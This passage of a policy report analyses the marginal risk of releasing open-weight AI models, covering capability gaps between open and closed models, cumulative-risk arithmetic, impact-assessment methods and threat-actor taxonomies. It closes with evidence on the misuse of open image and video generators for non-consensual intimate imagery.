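They also scored seven earlier studies against the six steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. On the fourth step, the studies of phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk. Those on voice-cloning scams and intimate imagery offered some, and only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material offered clear evidence. Its researchers first found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, then traced most of the generated images to the openly available Stable Diffusion models.

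The disinformation study has a typical gap. It showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that propagandists were short of text. Kapoor and colleagues thought that running fake accounts and getting past moderators probably cost more than the writing. Seven studies are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they discussed openness, not because they compared open models with alternatives. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. The review shows that there was little evidence about marginal risk in 2024, but it doesn't show that the risk was low.

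### Three baselines, three verdicts

The fourth step depends heavily on what an analyst counts as already available. In October 2023, MIT researchers examined what a malicious user could learn from an open language model about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They concluded that preventing the spread of model weights appeared necessary. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of the framework for general readers, points out that the MIT researchers had not compared the model with a web search. Later studies by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI made this comparison. In both, people with a language model were not significantly better at finding the information than people with only the internet.

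Web search was a reasonable baseline for the models of 2023. But failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there was none, and Stanford HAI warns against treating a low marginal risk today as proof of a low risk later. Models also surpass web search as they improve, so a developer that used it as the baseline now might have to withhold a model no more dangerous than dozens already on Hugging Face.

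The best existing open-weight model is a closer match to what an attacker has, since anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. OpenAI and Thinking Machines emphasised this baseline. For a fair comparison, a developer has to modify the existing model as thoroughly as the new one. The baseline also rises whenever somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

If a developer compares raw ability, the most permissive baseline is the best closed model. British and American government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench,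 which measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a flaw it is given. On raw ability, publishing Kimi K3 would add nothing to what AI could already do.

A criminal can't necessarily get that 76% out of the American models, though, because the developers run those models behind safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two closed OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. But AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it cautions that the results don't reflect what the models do in public use.

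It would be better to compare C*, the most an outsider could extract from the open weights, with the most they could extract from the closed model despite its safeguards. Releasing Kimi K3 would add a good deal if those safeguards held a criminal to the equivalent of 20%, but it might add almost nothing if a few carefully worded prompts got past them. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. However, the developer of an open model would struggle to measure a rival's safeguards, which can change the week after the release.

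### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open and closed models determines how much these last two baselines differ. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many tests of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking, and so does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a separate Epoch index. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that rates models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a person. The blog post *how far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

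| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks a model can complete | 5.7 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
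| *how far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

For each day in its study period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because an open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in as few as 5% of Epoch's statistical resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched more than eight months apart.

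Epoch says its figure may be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and closed companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. The blog post's results fit the first explanation, but its private tests may understate how well open models perform, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may serve slightly degraded versions.

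AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with no security background to problems for experts with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks and nobody was defending them. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

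All of these estimates are shorter than the lag of about a year given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They measure the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched, but a release threshold depends more on how long today's closed models will keep their lead. AISI noted in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

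AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave a partial answer by the end of the year. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three new and better-protected networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, while the hacking ability of models that anyone could download had risen.

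Comparing models only by their scores also leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss suggests that some attacks become practical only after hundreds of attempts, and for these a much cheaper model of equal ability could add real risk.

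### Small steps that add up

A steady gap with a rising level of ability is a problem for any rule that only compares. If open models stay five months behind, none of them ever overtakes the best closed model, and a developer that uses raw closed ability as its baseline can publish every time. The best open model is a stricter baseline, but it rises after each release. Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise the risk by up to 5% over the last one. After n releases that use the whole allowance, the risk is

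R_n = R_0 × 1.05^n

where R_0 is the risk at the start. Since 1.05^15 is about 2.08, fifteen releases that each passed the test would together have doubled the risk. With an allowance of 10%, it would take eight.

The real process would be less regular. Only a release that sets a new high raises the baseline, so the increases from ten similar models published in the same month would not compound. Defences may also improve in the meantime and lower the risk. A tiny risk is still tiny after it doubles, so the formula can't be used to judge whether the total is acceptable without a reliable estimate of R_0.

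Epoch's scores show a similar drift, although they measure general ability and not risk. These five open-weight models came out over eleven months:

| Model | Date | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
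| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps heavily with the previous model's, so at every step a developer could have said that its model was not clearly more capable than what people already had. But the ranges of the first and last models do not overlap.

Developers could stop the drift by using a fixed reference point. If they compared every new model with what people could do at the beginning of 2025, for example, a 5% allowance would limit the total increase to 5%, however many models they published. They would also have to limit the reference point to the tools and training methods of that date, because attackers get more out of old weights as methods improve.

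A fixed threshold works until somebody publishes a model far above it. Every later model of equal ability then fails the test, even though anyone can download the first one. The marginal comparison is most persuasive in this case, because a release that adds nothing to what people can already do causes no new harm, and withholding it protects no one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety tests. If OpenAI had withheld its model, attackers would probably have lost very little.

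That defence holds only if the release adds nothing, not even a lower price or greater ease of use, to what public models already offer. It doesn't cover a developer that expects a rival to publish soon, since that is a forecast. If three companies with similar models each publish because they expect the others to, attackers gain an ability they would not have had if all three had waited. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show a need for coordination but can't bring it about. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's comparison relied on "a moving target" and had no outside oversight. They want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

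A cumulative budget would limit the total increase in risk instead. Regulators might allow the risk to double over five years, for example, and each release would use up part of that allowance. Measuring how much each release uses would be difficult. The steps in the table above are between about 0.7 and 3.6 points, while the ranges of uncertainty are 9 to 11 points wide, and estimates of risk would be far less precise than these test scores. Adding up fifteen such estimates would also add up their errors. Measuring the whole increase since a fixed date would be more accurate, but regulators would again have to decide what to do once somebody has exceeded the limit. They would also have to decide who can use the budget. If developers could draw on it in order of release, they would have a reason to hurry, and no regulator could make American, Chinese and European companies share one budget.

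Periodic review would work with less exacting measurements. A public body would test the best downloadable models at regular intervals, repeating some tasks each time, and decide whether to tighten the rule for new releases. AISI already runs such tests for hacking, which is how it noticed that open models had improved while the gap between them and closed models stayed much the same. The reviews would have to be frequent, because with a lag of four to seven months, an ability that only closed models had at one annual review could appear in downloadable models well before the next.

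Published weights can't be recalled, so a review can only stop later releases, and that requires a ceiling on what a modified model may be able to do, regardless of what else is available. Tse and colleagues weigh openness against its marginal risk, but they also set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and they would have open-weight developers act at a lower level of ability than closed ones. Once a model above the ceiling is public, however, the ceiling is open to the same objection as a fixed reference point. A regulator could exempt models that add nothing to what is already available, but then a single release above the ceiling, by any developer in any country, would raise it for everyone.

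## What an impact assessment would have to supply

To set a ceiling on what a modified model may be able to do, a regulator needs a reason to choose one level over another, and the obvious reason is the harm it expects above that level. When researchers got GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, they learned what the model could do and what it cost, but not how much harm criminals could do in the same way. That depends on facts about people and institutions that testing the model won't reveal: how many criminals would try, how soon users install the updates, and what there is to steal from the computers that are still unprotected.

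An impact assessment is a structured estimate, made before release and checked afterwards, of whom a model would affect, how, and how badly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, general risk standards usually include such assessments in risk analysis, but AI developers mostly run capability evaluations at that stage, which can't express risk on their own. A capability evaluation doesn't show how likely or severe the harm would be, though an assessor needs its results to estimate both.

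### From ability to harm

Before a model's ability does any harm, somebody has to want to cause that harm and get the model running, and the model has to make their attempt more likely to succeed. The attempt then has to get past any existing defences, and the damage depends on the target.

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.3. They would judge an open release on four dimensions:

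- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, for what purpose and under what rules.
- **Threat source:** who or what could set off the harm, including careless users and faults in the model as well as attackers.
- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights, which earlier sections called C*.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering.

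The first three together determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds the society's resilience. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year or country but not in another. Open weights can improve resilience if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

This is a good list of what to look at, but Tse and colleagues give no units for any of the four dimensions and recommend a holistic judgement across all of them, so two careful developers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. They also write of "the receiving society", but a developer in a country with strong defences who releases weights openly sends them to every other country as well. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country in which somebody is likely to use the model for an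 attack.

### Describing the attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers a more exact way to describe attackers. It rates them on six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table gives each attribute's range and the ratings of two imaginary attackers, one interested in biological weapons and the other in cybercrime.

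| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into a chat window; makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | None; highly innovative mastery | Can plan an approach | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
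| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster; an institution of 100 or more | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Whatever the public can get; large permanent facilities | A shared university laboratory | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | One to six months | A day to a week |

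These two attackers would need different things from a model, though someone might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology and would mainly want help with planning, so Zhang suggests testing the model on long planning tasks with trained biologists as the users. The criminals know less about their targets, so a test should measure how much the model speeds up their research.

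Zhang's own examples show how easy it is to get such ratings wrong. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chat interfaces, but gives the researcher a rating meant for someone who runs their own model. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang puts them in a tier for people who control their own.

The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. At the other extreme, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making the nerve gas sarin. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with millions of dollars for computing alone, which is far beyond the means of most terrorists. The test was therefore a reasonable guide to the worst possible harm but a poor guide to its frequency.

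Zhang also read the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026. One of them, Magic, assumed an attacker with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million for computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and some described no attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing on the subject. This makes test results hard to compare. If two companies report that their models give attackers no meaningful help, one may have had a novice in mind and the other an expert.

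The taxonomy allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, so a developer has to choose a few, and Zhang wants the developer to name them before testing starts. But the six attributes describe only what an attacker can do. An estimate of harm also needs the number of people who have those abilities and the number of them who want to do harm.

### Access after publication

The number of attackers also depends on how easy the model is to use. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, sorts the obstacles to using a published model into three groups. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run it. Technical usability covers the skill required and the software that can replace it. Utility is whether the model does what a particular user wants, in a language they speak and with the right kind of output.

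Each of these can widen access for both good and bad purposes. A simple interface lets a biologist who can't program use a model, but apps with simple interfaces have also let people with no technical skill make sexual images of others. A model that works well in a less common language is useful to its speakers, but it also helps attackers reach them, often in places with few resources for monitoring abuse. Some abilities, such as writing disinformation, do little harm unless somebody can distribute the output.

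These obstacles tend to shrink after release, as volunteers compress large models to run on cheaper machines and others build interfaces for them. An assessor who counts only the people able to run the model on the first day will therefore count too few. The assessment should cover the access people are likely to have a year or two later, since the weights will still be in circulation.

### What uncertainty does to a fixed line

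Suppose that an assessor tries to put all this into one number for one kind of cyberattack. A simple formula for the harm that a release adds in a year is

H = N × Δp × D × m

where N is the number of attempts, Δp is the amount by which the model raises the chance that an attempt would succeed against an undefended target, D is the damage from each success, and m is the share of attacks that defences miss. The figures below are invented. In each row, the assessor knows the true value only to within a factor of ten.

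| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Added chance of success (Δp) | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| Damage per success (D) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Share that defences miss (m) | 5% | 50% |
| Added harm per year (H) | $5,000 | $50 million |

The highest estimate of the harm this model would add, $50 million a year, is 10,000 times the lowest, $5,000. If the law forbade releases that add more than $1 million of harm a year, the model's added harm would be 1/200 of the limit on the lowest estimate and 50 times the limit on the highest. Moving the limit wouldn't help much, because the model could fall on either side of any limit between the two estimates.

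It is unlikely that all four quantities sit at the same extreme, so the table exaggerates the problem somewhat. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the product spans a factor of

10^√(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 100

or about $50,000 to $5 million. A limit of $1 million still falls inside it. The errors probably aren't independent either. A model that turns out to be easier to use than expected would attract more attackers and help each of them more, so the realistic span is somewhere between 100 and 10,000.

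The formula also omits the successes of new attackers who would not have tried without the release, because it counts only the increase in each attempt's chance of success. The full difference in successes is N₁p₁ − N₀p₀, where the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the release. A cheap model could do harm by doubling the number of attempts even if each one was no more likely to succeed.

A perfect worst-case test would narrow only the second row. If the errors are independent, removing that row's uncertainty would reduce the span from a factor of 100 to about 54. All four measurements are equally valuable here because the ranges are equally wide, but usually one range will be much wider than the others, and measuring that quantity will help most. If the number of attempts were uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and the other quantities by a factor of ten, the product would span a factor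 of about 2,900. Knowing the added chance of success exactly would reduce this to roughly 2,100, while knowing the number of attempts exactly would reduce it to about 54.

A capability test alone can settle whether release is safe only if it shows that the modified model gives attackers no help, not even by saving them money.

### An attempt with real estimates

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to fill in a formula of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state agencies. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Defences came in through the chance of success, which they broke down into the steps of an attack:

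P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

Each s is a step such as getting into a network or taking control of more of it, and each probability is conditional on the previous step having worked. The researchers first used case histories and reports on known groups to estimate every quantity for attackers without AI. They then asked for new estimates, assuming the attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve certain hacking problems. Unrestricted use is close to what an open release provides.

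The work was laborious. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model in place of the experts. Where they could compare the two, the experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

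The results suggested that AI had already raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing, although neither of the hacking benchmarks behind the estimates tests a model's ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could see where they disagree, which seems a reasonable use of the method at this stage.

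The study also gives some guidance on what to measure first. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The difference may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. But across all nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the total.

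For common crimes such as ransomware, better counts of attacks and losses would probably help more than another capability test. Police, insurers and security companies are better placed to collect them than AI developers. For biological weapons, attempts are too rare for counts to help much, but the added chance of success is the easiest part to study by experiment. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet, though making a weapon takes much more than answering questions correctly. Earlier trials by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant difference.

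Developers can also test defences before release, but they seldom do. In the model tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, nobody was defending the simulated networks. Running the same attacks against a network with staff defending it would give some idea of m.

### Harms without a single event

The formula applies only to attempts that either succeed or fail, and some harms don't involve such attempts. A model that slightly favours some job applicants over others can harm a great many people if employers use it, even though nobody attacked them and no single decision looks wrong.

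*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) is the main attempt to list such harms for text, image, audio and video models. It found no official standard for which impacts to evaluate or how to evaluate them. It separates impacts that testers can examine in a model before anyone has chosen a use for it from those that researchers can study only in society. The first group covers bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. The second covers trust and personal autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and the wider environment.

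It is hard to set a fixed limit even for the first group. The social groups that matter in a test of bias differ between countries, and testers often reduce them to pairs, such as men and women, which leaves some people out. A test for stereotypes can also flag a factual statement, such as that lactose intolerance is common in a certain population. For such reasons, the guide concludes that nobody can fully standardise the evaluation of bias. A developer can compare two models on the same test, but a passing score in one country may mean little in another.

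Loss of trust is even harder to assess. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) treats political polarisation and trust in public media as effects to look for in society rather than in the model. A researcher would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes what people believe, and then separate the effect of one release from that of all the other models in use. It is doubtful that anyone could do this.

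It isn't even clear what to count. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that evaluators should borrow methods from the social sciences, where researchers define a concept before choosing a way to measure it. For example, trust in the news could mean how much of it people believe or how well they tell true reports from false ones. If fake videos make people more sceptical, the first measure would fall, but the second might rise.

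Developers have meanwhile been reporting less on these subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each for detail on the seven harms a tester can examine in the model, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Reporting on bias and environmental costs declined over the years, and only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the labour behind the data.

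The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The sample included outside studies because they evaluated one of these harms, but it included developers' reports whether or not they did. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the evaluation was. But the decline within single companies is harder to explain in these ways, and the interviews suggest a cause. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

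Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society as a whole, including trust, from their study. Nobody has a sound way to convert these effects into dollars and add them to the damage from cyberattacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable or whether improvements elsewhere can offset it. Until that is settled, an assessor would do better to report societal harms separately than to include them in a total, where they would be obscured.

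### Evidence that comes too late

The best evidence about attempts, damage and defences comes from watching people use a model. For an open-weight model, most of this evidence arrives after release, which the developer can't reverse, and some never arrives because nobody can observe what people do on their own computers. Waiting for this evidence would mean never releasing the model, since the developer can get it only by taking the risk first.

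Developers have several partial solutions, one of which is a trial with limited access. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in full, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings and then opened it more widely through an API. According to Tse and colleagues, the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Such a trial can reveal abilities that the developer missed and faults that would harm ordinary users. It is less informative about attackers, who don't apply to become vetted partners and have good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors. OpenAI faced the same limitation when it looked for misuse of GPT-2.

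Operators of hosted models can see attempted misuse, and Tse and colleagues suggest using it to infer what people might do with downloaded models. The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so operators can usually observe how people use a similar ability before an open model has it. The number of misuse attempts on a hosted service is probably lower than it would be with a downloaded model, because some people avoid the service for fear of being caught and others give up when the model refuses.

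After release, incident reports can show what went wrong. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on voluntary reports, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that these collections don't work well together. Incidents are also hard to trace to a particular model. Developers can watermark a model's output, but a user with the weights can remove the watermark. A rise in reports might therefore mean more harm, more interest from journalists, or criminals switching from one model to another.

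Researchers can also track derivatives, the modified versions of a model that people publish. They have methods for identifying which original a model came from, and have begun to map public repositories. This can show how quickly somebody removes the safeguards and how many people download the result, which improves the estimate of access. However, it misses private copies, and download counts don't show how many people use the model in an attack. The developer's restrictions on use also often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

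The most useful evidence may come from earlier releases. If a model has been public for a year and its abilities have led to few attacks, a slightly better one will probably not lead to many more. This inference is weakest when ability jumps, which is also when a developer most needs an estimate. The first model that can complete a whole attack by itself may attract people who had no use for its predecessors.

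These methods can improve the next release decision if the developer writes down its predictions before each release, though they can't undo a bad one. Risk standards already recommend comparing predicted with actual outcomes. A developer could state in advance how many incidents of each kind it expects within a year and where it would look for them. After several releases, outsiders would know whether its estimates tend to be too low, and by how much.

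### Who could carry it out

No single organisation has all the information an impact assessment needs. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its worst-case tests found. Security companies and public agencies know more about attackers and losses, and the people a biased model would affect often know best what the harm looks like. A credible assessment would have to combine what these groups know, preferably under the direction of someone who gains nothing from the release.

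Independent assessment is difficult to arrange. In many supposedly external audits of AI, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of its gpt-oss review, which is a mild form of the problem. Researchers have proposed paying assessors from a common fund, having a regulator assign them in rotation, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. Even then, few organisations have the expertise and computing power for the work.

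Zhang proposes an audit in two stages, modelled on ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. An outside body would first check that a developer had described its expected attackers on all six attributes, and then check each new model's tests against those descriptions. A public registry would hold the results. The scheme would make evaluations much easier to compare, but a developer that had planned for the wrong attackers could still pass, because the auditors would be checking that it had followed its own plan.

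For an assessment to be binding, a law would have to require it before release and attach a consequence to the result. The European Union's AI Act partly does this. Since August 2025, it has obliged providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that EU law also limits what regulators may demand. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, be the least restrictive of the equally effective options, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They add that regulators have little guidance on how to apply these tests to AI evaluations.

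An estimate that spans a factor of 10,000 would be hard to defend on the first of those grounds if it were used only to compare a total with a fixed threshold. A regulator would have a better case for requiring the parts that can be checked: a named set of attackers, a worst-case test matched to those attackers, a trial against working defences, and predictions to compare with later events. It could limit these requirements to models that a cheaper test had flagged.

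The law would also have to specify who is responsible for a mistake. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model in the most dangerous of their three risk zones, but they leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model and uses it to do harm. Until that is settled, a developer whose risk estimate proves far too low may bear very few of the consequences.

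## What followed the open release of image and video generators

Stable Diffusion has been public since August 2022, so researchers have more than four years of evidence about what people do with a published image generator. The clearest harm has been non-consensual intimate imagery, which is sexual images or video of real people made or shared without their consent. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a few companies' decisions about training data, safeguards and release largely shaped this abuse, and that the pattern is repeating with video.

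Kamachee and colleagues begin with two image generators from 2022. OpenAI launched the first, DALL-E 2, in April as a hosted service. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the output and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make intimate images of particular individuals.

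Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It had trained the model on lightly filtered web data that contained pornography and, as a researcher discovered in 2023, child sexual abuse material. Modified versions of the model became the main tools for making intimate images of people without their consent. The dataset's publisher released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original.

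The American clearing house for child exploitation reports received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. The reports also cover other uses of AI, such as writing grooming guides, so image generators can't account for all of the increase. The two models of 2022 differed in both openness and training data, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

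### Which video models people used

Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They grouped these into ten families, each including all of a model's versions and modifications.

To count how people used each model family, the researchers explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which gave no usable counts. They settled on six Reddit forums (three for ordinary AI art and three for sexual content), the model-sharing site Civitai, and an archive of models from Civitai. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual search results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that people used the family disproportionately for sexual content. On Reddit, Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08% of the sexual results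 and 15.79% of the others, a ratio of 2.54.

| Model family | Discussion on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The researchers say these four families are all disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan, which is above 1 on every measure, and mixed for the others. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each exceed 1 on only one of three measures. The remaining six families are below 1 wherever the researchers could count them.

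Sexual use was concentrated in very few models. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for about 86% of the sexual results on Reddit. But Wan was popular for other uses too, and on Civitai it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the other videos.

The counts are crude. Two of the model families, Cosmos and Mochi, have names that are also ordinary words, so a search of an art forum may have picked up unrelated posts and made misuse of those models look rarer than it is. On Civitai, the researchers found sexual videos by searching for explicit words but counted the other videos with an empty search and a filter, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. They also searched only English-language platforms.

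A bigger limitation is that the study counted sexual content of every kind, including fictional characters and consenting adults, because searching for actual abuse would have been unethical and possibly illegal. It assumed that a model's popularity for sexual content in general indicates its popularity for abuse. This is plausible, since both require much the same ability, but the study did not measure abuse directly.

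### What filtering did to Stable Diffusion

Later versions of Stable Diffusion help separate the effect of training data from that of openness, because Stability AI published the weights of all of them. It trained the 1.x versions on largely unfiltered data. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered out adult content. It appears to have resumed training on sexual content with Stable Diffusion XL in July 2023, although the model's technical report doesn't describe how the company handled such material.

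Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each generation that users had uploaded to Civitai and tagged as sexual, and gave the ratio of these to other models. Dividing the count by the ratio gives the approximate number of other models, which the last two columns of the table use.

| Generation | Models tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (implied) | Sexual share of all models (implied) |
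|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 | 17% |
| XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 | 41% |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer sexual models than 1.x, which looks like a spectacular success for filtering. But it also had about 81 times fewer models of every other kind. The drop splits into two factors:

37,075 / 186 ≈ 81 × 2.5 ≈ 200

General popularity fell by a factor of 81, and the number of sexual models relative to the rest fell by a factor of 2.5. If version 2.x had kept the ratio of 1.x, it would have had about 460 sexual models instead of 186.

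Adjusting for popularity may correct too much, because the filter could be one reason version 2.x was unpopular. One Reddit user quoted in the study wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images. Another complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which has little to do with the filter. The filter reduced the number of sexual models by a factor of about 200 if it caused all of the loss of popularity, and by a factor of about 2.5 if it caused none of it. The data can't show where the true factor lies in this range, and the researchers mention changes in the model's design and in users' preferences as other possible causes.

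Searches for sexual images on Civitai showed a similar pattern, with 128 results for version 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for XL. These numbers, too, partly reflect popularity. Counts of search results are also a poor measure of harm, because models with the same tag might produce anywhere from none to thousands of abusive images.

Filtering one version also did not reduce total abuse by anything like the same factor, because the 1.x weights were still available and people who wanted sexual images could keep using them. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that filtered open weights can be much less useful for making such images than unfiltered ones. If the filter did drive users away, it also drove away people with innocent projects.

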